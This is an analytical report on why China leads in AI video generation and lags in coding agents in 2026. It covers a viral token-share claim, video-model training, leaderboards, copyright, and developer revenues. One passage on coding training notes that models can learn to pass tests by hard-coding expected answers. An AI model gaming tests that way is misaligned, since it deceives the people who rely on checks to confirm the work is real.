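The wage argument also can't explain China's strength in video without the country's unusual demand for short dramas. Actors, camera operators and editors earn less in China than in Hollywood too, so a generator that replaces them saves less money there. Based on wages alone, we would expect China to have a smaller market for video generators as well as for coding agents.

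Video generators also let studios make dramas they couldn't afford to film. 中文在线 told investors that many male viewers want science fiction, war and fantasy, which had been too expensive to film for dramas watched on phones. When a studio generates a space battle it could never have paid to film, it gains a drama it can sell rather than saving a film crew's wages. The value of that drama depends on the audience, not on local pay. The company described this as supply creating demand, and some of the demand in 2026 is a result of the technology.

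### Buying software and building it

Chinese firms often write their own software instead of renting it. Ngai and Leung attribute China's small software market partly to this habit and to a low willingness to pay for services. Lower pay than in the United States probably encourages the habit, because it makes in-house programmers cheaper relative to a subscription, at least where the seller charges similar prices in both countries.

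Immature cloud services and networks also slowed the start of subscription software in China in the 2000s, according to AI Proem, because such software runs on the seller's computers and reaches the customer over the internet. In the United States, companies such as Microsoft got customers used to paying every year for each employee who used a program. Microsoft could then sell Copilot, the AI assistant it added to Office, to the same departments under the same kind of contract. A Chinese developer without such contracts has to persuade customers to pay for software and for AI at the same time.

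Cloud services are now common in China, and many firms already keep their data there, so connecting an AI tool takes less work than it would have ten years ago. AI Proem observed in late 2025 that companies as large as ByteDance and Alibaba were paying for outside coding tools such as Cursor, an American code editor with built-in AI. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have since added agents to their own office software, and they are hiring engineers to install AI inside customers' businesses.

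Business revenue at two Chinese AI developers also rose sharply in the first half of 2026, to about 8 times that of a year earlier at MiniMax and about 28 times at Zhipu. Both started from very little, and MiniMax earns most of its money abroad, so its growth is weak evidence of demand in China. An entrepreneur who sells business AI in both countries told 降噪NoNoise that he or she still finds American customers more willing to pay.

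The change will not necessarily lead Chinese firms to buy software the way American firms do. Coding agents make it cheaper to build software in-house, so firms that never subscribed to much software may pay for AI models instead. They would then be good customers for coding agents while the market for software subscriptions stayed small. If they pay for Cursor, which is made by an American company, part of their spending helps finance AI development in the United States.

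### The claim about China's tokens

On October 10, 2026, a post on Chinese social media claimed that 55% of the tokens used in China went to short dramas, short videos and other entertainment, while 58% of those used in the United States went to programming, research and business automation. The post concluded that, with AI, the Chinese had once again turned gunpowder into fireworks. This refers to a complaint, which goes back to the writer Lu Xun, that China invented gunpowder and used it for fireworks while the West used it for guns.

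The claim changed as people repeated it. "Tokens" became "compute", "short dramas and video generation" became "feel-good dramas", and "software development" became "research". By the middle of the month, people were arguing about why China spent half of its AI computing power on trashy serials and only 15% on research. State newspapers published rebuttals. Global Times' *Are AI-generated short dramas a waste of computing power?* (2026) ran in a column the newspaper had started to answer Western criticism of the Chinese economy.

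The 55% figure comes from executives at 中文在线, who told a group of funds and brokers in early June that AI short dramas and video generation accounted for 55% of all tokens used in China, e-commerce and marketing for 24%, and software development for 15%. The record of the meetings refers to "industry call data" but gives no source or method. The company had reasons to favor a high figure. It makes about 150 AI dramas a month, and it told the same investors that heavy token use gave big producers an edge because small studios could not easily afford to make the best dramas. 财新's *中国半数token消耗靠AI短剧？* (2026) found no credible third-party data on what Chinese users spend tokens on.

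Such data would be hard to produce. A server log records that a video model made a ten-second clip, but usually not whether the clip was for a drama, an advertisement or a game. A national figure would also require full records from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the other providers. The company's categories also overlap, because "video generation" is a technique and "marketing" is a purpose, so a generated video that sells shoes belongs in both.

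Even the national total is unclear. CGTN (2026), citing the National Data Bureau, put China's use in March 2026 at 140 trillion tokens a day, of which Doubao's models handled more than 120 trillion. For June, a government research institute put the total at 500 trillion a day, while Doubao's models handled about 180 trillion. If both totals were right, use of all other models would have grown from less than 20 trillion to about 320 trillion in three months. The two bodies more likely counted different things.

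A rough calculation suggests that short dramas use far less than half of either total. According to 三言财经's *55%Token流向AI短剧* (2026), video models commonly bill about 100,000 tokens for a five-second clip, and studios make three or four attempts at each shot. A 90-minute drama has 1,080 five-second clips, so it takes about 430 million tokens at four attempts per clip. China released about 1,500 AI dramas a day in the first half of 2026, which comes to roughly 650 billion tokens a day, or less than 0.5% of the lower national total. If studios released only one in ten of the dramas they generated, the share would still be below 5%. Unless the official totals leave out most video tokens, other kinds of video would have to supply nearly all of the 55%.

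### Tokens and computing power

In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In a video model, it is a small patch of the picture over a short stretch of time, so a total that combines the two mixes different units. According to 三言财经, one five-second clip uses about as many tokens as the complete script of a 100,000-character drama. 中文在线 reported that lifelike AI dramas in high definition use two to three times as many tokens as cartoon-style ones in lower definition, so a higher token count does not necessarily mean that people watched more dramas.

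Two models can do very different amounts of computing on the same number of tokens. A language model normally passes each token through its network about once, while a video model starts from random noise and refines the whole clip over many passes. AppSo describes a test by the chipmaker Nvidia in which a five-second clip contained about 72,000 tokens, and the model processed all of them about 40 times. The amount of computing in each pass also depends on the size of the model.

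If video made up 55% of all tokens, this repeated processing should make its share of computing power even higher. But on October 19 Liu Xing, Doubao's head of public relations, called the published data unreliable and wrote that only about 10% of ByteDance's total computing power went to training and running video-generation models. Liu also agreed with a commenter who said that language models use more tokens than video models because agents read so much text over many rounds of work (罗, 2026, *豆包辟谣"国内超一半算力在造爽剧"*).

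Liu's figure is a spokesman's estimate for one company. But ByteDance makes Seedance, the video model that set off China's boom in AI dramas, so one would expect video to take an unusually large share of its computing power. The 10% figure therefore contradicts the version of the claim in which half of China's computing power goes to dramas. It doesn't show what share of tokens goes to video, because it is a share of all the company's computing, including work that nobody measures in tokens.

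Demand for video could influence what ByteDance develops even if video uses only a small share of computing power. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, told 张 and 邓 (2026), in *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*, that the video model Seedance brought in more than half of the division's income from selling access to models in 2026. He had earlier named video creation and agents as the main causes of growth in Doubao's token use, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026).

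### The American 58%

The post gave no clear source for its American figure. 降噪NoNoise found a likely one in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models through a single account. In late 2025, programming and technology each made up 29% of the tokens that OpenAI's models handled there, for a total of 58%. The match with the post's figure could be a coincidence, but no better candidate has turned up.

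If this is the source, the figure describes one company's customers on one marketplace. It leaves out everyone who pays OpenAI directly, including ChatGPT subscribers. The study covers only language models, so it can't show how much Americans used video generation. Software assigned the categories based on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, and the "technology" category isn't the same as business automation.

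OpenAI's customers on OpenRouter are also not all American. More than half of the marketplace's use came from outside the United States. Chinese models likewise have customers outside China. In the week of October 5 to 11, 2026, Chinese models handled about 87 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, by 界面新闻's count, while the American models on its list handled 19 trillion. Users in China may have accounted for only a small share of the Chinese models' tokens. In the 2025 study, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of weekly tokens over a year, but only 5% of tokens belonged to prompts in simplified Chinese. Some Chinese programmers write their prompts in English, so language is only a rough guide to where users live.

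Sorting tokens by the nationality of the model also understates China's interest in programming. DoNews' *"美国AI提生产力，中国AI造奶头乐"是伪命题吗？* points out that many programmers at large Chinese companies write code with Anthropic's Claude, so their work is counted as American.

The contrast depends on which companies are compared. On OpenRouter, programming and technology together made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens, while programming made up only about 18% for Google's models. Among Chinese models, programming accounted for 40% to 60% of the tokens for Alibaba's Qwen, well above OpenAI's 29%, but role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that, across all models on the marketplace, half of the classified tokens went to programming and a fifth to technology. Applying the method that probably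 produced the American 58% to Qwen would suggest that people in China use AI largely for programming.

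## Short video and the making of video generators

The popularity of short dramas gives Chinese developers a reason to build video generators. Whether it also helps them build better ones depends on what goes into such a model.

### How developers train a video generator

A developer starts with a huge collection of clips, each with a written description, and compresses every clip into a much smaller set of numbers. The developer then mixes those numbers with random noise, like the static on an old television, and trains the model to tell the two apart. In one common method the mixture is

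$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

where *x*₀ is the compressed clip, *ε* is pure noise, and *t*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture is noise. The model receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the description *c*, and predicts the difference between the noise and the clip. The developer adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to make the average error of its prediction *v* as small as possible:

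$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\varepsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose one of the numbers in a clip is 4, the noise is −2 and *t* is 0.5. The mixture is 1, and the correct prediction is −2 − 4 = −6. Subtracting half of −6 from 1 gives the original 4. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and makes many such subtractions in small steps, guided by the user's description.

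The descriptions matter as much as the clips. If a clip of a limping man is described only as "a man in a room," the model can't learn from it what "limping" means. After the main stage of training, developers usually train the model further on a smaller set of excellent clips and on people's judgments of which of two generated clips is better.

A short-video industry could give the makers of video generators clips from its apps, feedback from its creators and viewers, and money from the studios and advertisers that buy generated video.

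### From Sora to Gemini Omni

OpenAI previewed its video model Sora in February 2024. Sora was a diffusion transformer, which cuts a compressed clip into patches and relates each patch to the others within a frame and across time. Kuaishou released Kling, which had the same design, in June 2024, half a year before OpenAI released Sora to the public.

ByteDance chose a different design. Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, an English version of the reporting by 张 and 邓, describes two rival video teams inside the company. One adapted a still-image network to generate video. This looked faster and safer, but the design had less room to improve, and Kling led for most of the following year. A marketing head at another video company said Kling once held nearly 80% of the market. ByteDance combined its video work at the end of 2024 and switched to the transformer design, but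 Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 still trailed Kling in China and were clearly behind Google's Veo.

Seedance 2.0 followed in February 2026. It accepts text, pictures, sound and video together, and produces up to 15 seconds of video with matching sound. It can generate several camera shots in a single pass, which helps a character look the same in each. In early April Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 appeared on Arena and on Artificial Analysis, another website that ranks models by blind votes. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, the two Chinese models took the top two places on both sites. OpenAI had announced in March that it would discontinue Sora.

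In *China Pulls Ahead in AI Video Race*, an article for China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, Gong (2026) reported that the Financial Times had concluded that Chinese companies had moved ahead in video. Gong also cites Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026, in which Chinese models held eight of the top ten places on VBench-2.0, a benchmark that uses software to grade clips for qualities such as accurate human anatomy, realistic physics and how closely they follow the request. That count shows that many Chinese companies make good models, but not who makes the best one.

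In October the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE tested models that turn a still picture into video. It ranks only Chinese models and lists foreign ones for comparison, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). On November 5 Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first on both of Arena's video leaderboards, and Google cut the model's price by 30%, DoNews reported.

| 2026 | Ranking | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
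| April | Arena, text to video | Seedance 2.0 first (1,460), HappyHorse 1.0 second (1,444) | *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* |
| April | Artificial Analysis, four categories | HappyHorse 1.0 first in three, Seedance 2.0 in one | *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* |
| Early September | Arena | Alibaba's Wan 3.0 enters in the top three | IT之家 |
| October | SuperCLUE, picture to video | MiniMax H3 71.46, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash 67.38, Wan 3.0 66.63 | 快科技 |
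| November 5 | Arena, both video tables | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash first | DoNews |
| November 9 to 15 | Arena | Seedance 2.0 sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh, Wan 3.0 eighth | IT之家 |

In April the two voting sites disagreed about which Chinese model was best. The gaps were small, and Arena still marked its scores as preliminary. By the chess formula, Seedance's 16-point lead means voters would prefer it about 52 times in 100. The disagreement matters little for a comparison between countries, since both sites put Chinese models in the first two places.

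By November the sites may also have ranked the two countries' models differently. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that at least one open-weight model was in the top three on Artificial Analysis but does not name it. If that model is Chinese, Artificial Analysis ranked a Chinese model higher than Arena did, since no Chinese model was above sixth on Arena in mid-November.

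China fell from first place to sixth in seven months, at least on Arena, while Chinese studios were buying more generated video than ever. Domestic demand can't explain that fall, but it could help explain why so many of the good models are Chinese.

### Clips from the apps

Douyin and Kuaishou hold enormous numbers of clips of people cooking, dancing and quarreling. A developer who removes the unusable clips and describes the rest could train a model on almost every kind of everyday movement. Gong quotes the Financial Times as arguing that these platforms give their owners a training advantage "difficult for competitors to replicate."

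But according to Cheng's sources, ByteDance used almost no Douyin data for Seedance. It bought large amounts of film and television footage instead and used language models to break it down into scripts and storyboards, which gave each shot a detailed description. For movement, the team chose films with a lot of running and jumping. It also recorded video games and used specialized data on building interiors.

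Developers have plausible reasons to prefer films to short videos as training data. Short videos often have captions and stickers over the picture, and beauty filters change people's faces. Footage from a handheld phone teaches a model little about how a professional moves a camera. A clip's title may be a joke unrelated to what happens in it, so the developer has to pay for new descriptions. A film has a script, steady lighting and the same actors in scene after scene, which is much closer to what a drama studio wants to generate.

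Cheng relies on anonymous insiders, and ByteDance has reasons to play down its use of Douyin users' clips. Nobody has published a direct test comparing the same model trained with and without those clips. Kuaishou may also have made more use of its own library for Kling than ByteDance did of Douyin's. Still, Cheng's account is the most detailed one of how the leading Chinese model of early 2026 was developed, and it contradicts the popular explanation.

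Even a very useful video library would not give China an advantage over the United States, because Google has owned YouTube since 2006. Google had that library both in April, when Chinese models were ahead, and in November, when its own model was, so the library alone does not explain the ranking. Market share fits the argument somewhat better, since by Cheng's account Google's Veo held nearly half of the world market in mid-2026 and Seedance was second. But that would make a video library an advantage for a few large companies in both countries.

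### Feedback from creators and viewers

A studio that generates a shot four times and keeps one version has in effect judged that version better than three others. A 90-minute drama made this way from five-second clips would produce 3,240 such comparisons. The last stage of training needs this kind of judgment, but the developer can use the studio's choices only if the contract lets it see them and use them.

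These judgments contain errors, since the editor may keep a clip because the deadline is close or because an actor happens to look toward the door. Data from viewers is even less useful for improving a generator. Someone who leaves a drama after ten seconds may have disliked the story, the voices or a hand with six fingers, but the app records only that the person left. A platform can use that record to choose which dramas to recommend, but an engineer can't tell from it what to fix.

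ByteDance pays people to make the judgments that viewers can't supply. More than 1,000 employees evaluate data for Seedance alone, according to Cheng, whereas several dozen would be a relatively large team at a leading video startup. Many Seedance engineers have more than a dozen data workers who prepare material for experiments and collect complaints and suggestions from users. Any company with enough money could hire such a team, although lower wages make it cheaper in China.

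Customer feedback does not seem to have been decisive in the competition between Kling and ByteDance. Kling had most of the customers through much of 2025, and therefore most of their feedback. One video producer told Cheng's sources at 36Kr that it had used Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 only a few hundred times in a year and spent most of its money on Kling. ByteDance then overtook Kling with a model it had developed with little help from professional customers.

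Feedback may influence what a model is good at more than how good it is overall. Drama producers praised Seedance 2.0 for telling a story across several shots, keeping characters consistent and matching sound to picture, all of which they need every day. Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds and lets users specify the picture at several points in each clip. Kuaishou designed a faster and cheaper version for short dramas and advertisements, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026).

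In November, DoNews gave four Chinese video models the same prompts. Seedance 2.5 did best on a fistfight and on a scene where a man's face goes from grief to joy and back. Kling 4.0 did best on a video of a row of swinging steel balls, which tests physics, and Wan 3.0 did best at copying objects from pictures the tester supplied. One tester's impressions are weak evidence, but Seedance's strengths, faces and fights, are what one would expect a model to learn for short dramas.

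Some feedback also comes from abroad. Kuaishou says film festivals and a contest for Kling users have given it feedback from real creative work. The contest drew more than 10,000 entries from several countries, and its award ceremony was held in Seoul, according to ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's call with analysts.

### Money from studios and advertisers

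Money is the best documented of the three contributions. In April 2026 ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, offered the full version of Seedance 2.0 only to companies that agreed to spend at least 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) in a year. Cheng reports that several large drama producers, including 中文在线, accepted, that some paid as much as 50 million yuan at once, and that smaller companies tried to pool their orders to reach the minimum. One buyer said his company was now begging to buy from salespeople who had pleaded for its business the year before.

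ByteDance charges about 1 yuan per second of video, nearly double the price of comparable Chinese models. Generating a 100-minute drama therefore costs 6,000 yuan if every clip succeeds on the first attempt, or 24,000 yuan at four attempts per clip. Wang Xiaoshu, a drama distributor, told 36Kr that producing such a drama with AI costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan in total, compared with 500,000 to 1 million yuan for filming it. At four attempts per clip, about a quarter to a half of the AI production budget goes to the company that owns the generator, a larger share than most suppliers to a film crew get.

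Most of this money appears to be profit before research costs. Estimates of Seedance 2.0's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the model, range from 70% to 90%, though the head of Volcano Engine says the real figure is lower. Individual users pay too. By one outside estimate, Dreamina, the ByteDance app known as Jimeng in China, took in 140 million yuan in March and at least 210 million in April.

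Advertisers, like studios, buy generated video because it costs less than filming. The head of Volcano Engine gave the example of an advertisement that costs 100 yuan per second to film and a few yuan to generate. He thinks customers will switch only if the gain is at least two or three times the cost of switching. Some of the savings return to ByteDance, because a company that spends less on making an advertisement can spend more on showing it on Douyin.

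ByteDance also encourages the demand that its generator serves. Its drama app, Hongguo, multiplies a producer's share of advertising income by 60 to 80 for lifelike AI dramas and by 40 for filmed ones, though the multiplier for filmed dramas applies to a larger base. The lower costs and higher payments led studios to stop most of their filming. Part of the demand for Seedance therefore comes from ByteDance's own pricing, and that part is not an independent cause of Seedance's success.

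The timing also fits the demand explanation poorly. ByteDance began to invest in training Seedance 2.0 in December 2025, when few customers were paying for Seedance, so sales of the older versions can't have covered much of the cost. Expected sales could have justified the investment, since Kling earned more than 1 billion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Titans Tussle in AI Video Gold Rush* (2026), which was good evidence of a market. Household viewing also contributed indirectly, because advertising on Douyin helps pay for everything ByteDance does. But the company could spend that income on any kind of AI, and it gave language models priority over Seedance when it assigned its chips.

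Paying customers can even slow a developer down. During 2025 Kuaishou's leaders made commercial success an important goal for Kling, and as a result invested less in its next model. A former Kuaishou insider told 36Kr that Seedance 2.0 had made the company realize its mistake. Within months, Seedance 2.0 was handling close to 70% of requests on one platform that offers many video models.

### Same customers, different results

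ByteDance and Kuaishou have served the same viewers and studios since 2024. Kuaishou's Kling was well ahead for most of that time, and then ByteDance's Seedance was. Because both companies faced roughly the same demand, their internal choices must explain which one led.

Cheng describes one of those choices. At a dinner in late 2025, Zeng Yan, who leads the Seedance model, told her manager that she wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought this too aggressive and preferred about 100 billion, because chips were scarce. A senior executive at the table said that the company could find the resources, and the heads of the research division later backed her. A person familiar with the work credited the result to Zeng's insistence on a large enough model and rich enough data, neither of which has much to do with Douyin's audience. People tend to explain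 a success by the boldest decision that preceded it, though, and nobody knows how the smaller model would have turned out.

The success of MiniMax and Alibaba is harder to explain by demand. Neither has a leading short-video platform, yet Alibaba's models reached first place on Artificial Analysis in April and the top three on Arena in September. In October, SuperCLUE ranked MiniMax and Alibaba first and second among Chinese companies, ahead of ByteDance and Kuaishou.

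Domestic demand could support a whole group of Chinese video developers by giving each of them customers, even if owning a short-video app adds little. Alibaba owns the streaming site Youku, and the merchants on its shopping sites need product clips. MiniMax can sell to the same drama studios as ByteDance, and its video model, Hailuo, has long been its main source of revenue. But this explanation fits MiniMax less well, because its sales are mostly foreign.

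Skilled people are another possible link between the Chinese companies. Kling's technical founder left Kuaishou in 2025. Other core researchers reportedly followed in August 2026, and another senior engineer, Li Han, left in November after less than five months in the job, according to DoNews. Engineers take their experience with them when they change employers, so a country with several strong teams can produce more such teams regardless of what its people watch.

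Cheng also points to timing. Chinese companies started late in language models, but they began work on video at almost the same time as American companies and had no lead to make up. He thinks China's many video creators also made ByteDance and Kuaishou quicker to notice the opportunity and better at turning a model into a product. This resembles Linder's argument about entrepreneurs and is compatible with everything above, but it gives demand a smaller role. On this account, demand draws companies into a field early, and the quality of their models then depends on engineers, data and chips.

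### Copyright and content filters

China's lead in the spring of 2026 may also have come from greater freedom to use other people's films and faces. Films are excellent training material, and a generator that produces imitations of famous actors will please more users than one that blocks them.

Soon after Seedance 2.0 came out in China, someone used it to make a clip showing the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Six large Hollywood studios then demanded that ByteDance stop training its models on copyrighted material and prevent users from making clips based on such material. ByteDance halted some features and the overseas release, according to Caixin, and Volcano Engine built a system for handling copyright.

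That spring ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut in many countries, including the United States. In those countries, the app blocks pictures with real faces or copyrighted characters and puts an invisible watermark on every clip. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that it was unclear whether customers who reached the model through other companies faced the same limits, and that the dispute with the studios remained unresolved. In China, ByteDance's version for large customers let them use real people's likenesses if they held a license.

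It is hard to judge how much the films helped because ByteDance has not disclosed its training data. Cheng's sources describe buying film and television footage, but buying a copy doesn't necessarily give a company the right to train a model on it. American developers face similar accusations, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in 2025. If Chinese companies did gain from using films that their American rivals avoided, the advantage came from the law or from the legal risk each company would accept, not from demand from Chinese viewers.

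Filters directly affect SuperCLUE's rankings, because a model gets zero points for any task that it refuses or can't complete within its limits. According to 快科技, by October this was lowering the scores of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and the Chinese model PixVerse V6, which had restrictions on real people, clip length or content. 快科技 does not list MiniMax H3 among the affected models, and fewer refusals may account for some of its lead.

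China also restricts AI video. Caixin reports that a Beijing court ruled in favor of the actress Dilraba Dilmurat in a dispute over an AI likeness. A rule from March requires labels on AI content, and six platforms removed more than 37,000 clips and acted against 3,400 accounts. A separate campaign took down about 29,000 videos on sensitive themes. A Chinese model may accept a request for a Hollywood star but refuse one that touches on politics, so whether its filter is looser depends on the request.

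### A record audience and a loss at Kuaishou

Kuaishou has a vast audience in China, drama makers who advertise to that audience, and its own video generator, but these were not enough to keep it profitable in the third quarter of 2026. It lost about 960 million yuan, after a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier. Revenue fell by 11.1% to 31.6 billion yuan, even though the app's average daily users reached a record 417 million, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss*.

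Kuaishou's daily users grew by only 0.3%, and they spent less time in the app on average. According to a report by the bank Nomura, cited by DoNews, viewing time in August was 25% higher than a year earlier on Douyin and 16% lower on Kuaishou. Kuaishou's advertising revenue fell by 11.1%, mainly because online merchants spent less, and its live streaming revenue fell by 19%.

Kuaishou did not publish Kling's revenue for the quarter. It includes Kling in "other services," together with online shopping and games, and revenue in this category grew just 1.5% to about 6 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网财经's *从狂赚45亿到巨亏近10亿，互联网巨头股价大跌76%* (2026). Brokers had expected about 850 million yuan from Kling, the same as in the second quarter. A year earlier, Kling's revenue was a little over 300 million yuan, according to The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months*.

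If the brokers were right, Kling's sales nearly tripled in a year but stopped growing between the spring and the summer. Kling would also have added about 550 million yuan to a category that grew by only 90 million, so the rest of the category would have shrunk by about 8%. Kling would account for less than 3% of Kuaishou's revenue.

Kling's costs were much larger than its sales. Kuaishou's research spending rose by 1.5 billion yuan from the year before, to 5.2 billion, and the finance chief attributed the increase mainly to Kling. The increase was nearly twice Kling's estimated sales. Kuaishou expects to invest 26 billion yuan in 2026, compared with about 11 billion in 2025, mostly in computing power for Kling and its other large models, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). ByteDance plans to invest almost eight times as much.

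Short drama was booming on Kuaishou. By September, the number of dramas with viewers on an average day was more than 350% higher than in January. Advertising spending by drama makers and similar companies more than doubled from the year before. But those companies could make their dramas with models other than Kling. According to DoNews, ByteDance's Seedance reaches nearly 95% of short-drama producers, so many of the dramas that people watch on Kuaishou come from a rival's model. ByteDance therefore collected much of the money from the demand for video generators that Kuaishou's audience created.

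Kuaishou opened Kling 4.0 to everyone on October 15, after the quarter had ended. The chief executive told analysts that Kling's billings then rose, and that both the number of users and the amount each one paid grew (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). The improvement followed the release of a better model, while the company was warning of weaker traffic on its app.

Kling now also has money from outside investors, including Tencent, Alibaba's cloud division and Baidu. At the end of October it completed a sale of shares to them for 19.8 billion yuan, nearly six years of revenue at its second-quarter rate. The deal valued Kling at about $18 billion, more than the stock market value of all of Kuaishou, even though Kuaishou still owns about 68% of Kling.

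## Business software and the making of coding agents

Money was the best-documented link between short video and video generators, and it matters even more for coding agents. An American firm can buy a coding tool under the kind of contract it already has for other software, and the tool's developer spends the income on compute and training. Programmers who use the tool at work find out where it fails, and a version that fixes those failures sells better. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI.

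Existing contracts seem to help Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell to businesses. Nearly half of its revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan's article on the prospectus for its public share offering, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). A bank that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude to that account, which is easier than getting its purchasing department to approve a new supplier.

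### Why coding suits this loop

A computer can check much of a programmer's work by running it. Suppose a developer takes a real bug from a public program, along with tests that the program passes only when the bug is gone. A model in training makes *n* attempts to fix the bug, and the computer gives attempt *i* a reward *r* of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One common method then compares each attempt with the average:

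$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j$$

Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely when *A*, the attempt's score minus the group's average, is positive, and less likely when it is negative. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so *A* is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Nobody has to look at the code to calculate these values, whereas a person has to judge whether an actor's grief in a generated video is convincing.

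If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. The most useful tasks are those the model solves about half the time, and they become harder to find as it improves. Customers' everyday use of the model is a good source of them. When a programmer deletes a suggested change or asks for the same repair three times, the model's developer can see what kind of task the model can almost do. Firms often forbid the developer to train on their code, but its engineers can write a similar exercise without copying any of it.

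Tests also miss some problems. A model can learn to pass them by writing the expected answers into the program, or with code that nobody could maintain. Experienced programmers eventually notice this, so their complaints are useful even when the code passes its tests. Their employers are also willing to pay for improvements, at least where programmers' salaries are high.

The people who develop coding agents are among their heaviest users. An engineer whose agent breaks a training program can report the fault to a colleague the same day, and every improvement speeds up work on the next model. AI companies therefore have a reason to improve coding agents apart from customer demand. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop," or having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.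 Chinese AI companies have the same reason to improve coding agents, however little Chinese firms spend on software.

### What the developers earn

Chinese AI firms' revenue and profits were far behind those of American firms in September 2026, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. The study put the annualized revenue of seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The table also gives Rhodium's estimates for the smaller developers, taken from China Money Network, and OpenAI's gross margin, taken from *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026).

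| Developer | Annualized revenue, 2026 | Gross margin | Company value per dollar of annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – | – |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | 26% (first half of 2026) | $46 |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | – | $50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% (first half of 2026) | – |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% (July 2026) | $163 |
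| Kuaishou | about $0.4 billion, by subtraction | – | – |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 33% (2025) | $34 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | $21 |

The smaller figures are rough. Zhipu gave investors a figure of $1.8 billion, and a similar study by Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's at about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's estimate, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Neither correction would change a tenfold gap much.

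Price may account for most of that gap. Rhodium estimates that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models, $1 to $2 on the most expensive GPT models and $2 to $4 on the top Claude models. If the Chinese developers sold as many tasks as the two American companies at a tenth of the price, their revenue would be a tenth as large. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access, so they leave out whatever AI adds to advertising or online shopping.

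OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies keep 30% of the price of those sales, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to about $55 billion. Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI only if the cloud companies kept more than three-quarters of the price.

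Business customers provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and 40% of OpenAI's, 降噪NoNoise reports. At the rates in the table, they pay the two companies about $68 billion a year, which is more than the Chinese software market. Both companies sell worldwide, so not all of this is American demand. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. At that rate, they pay Anthropic about as much as the seven Chinese developers receive from all their customers combined.

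Sales to businesses also tend to leave more money for research than sales to households. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had a gross margin of 69.4% on its services for developers and firms but 4.7% on its consumer apps, according to 张. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, and OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year serving the rest.

The split between video and other AI is closer to what the demand explanation predicts. Seedance accounts for more than half of ByteDance's sales of model access, so it and Kuaishou's Kling together bring in at least $2.4 billion, more than a fifth of the Chinese total, though some of their revenue comes from abroad. In the United States, the video company Runway had annualized revenue of $200 million in September, about 0.2% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Google's video sales would raise the American share, but they would have to exceed $20 billion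 a year to bring it to a fifth.

### From revenue to research

Anthropic took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.07 for every dollar. Its operating margin that quarter was 19%, excluding stock-based pay and some other items. By then, customers were paying for research as well as for the models they used. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised from investors.

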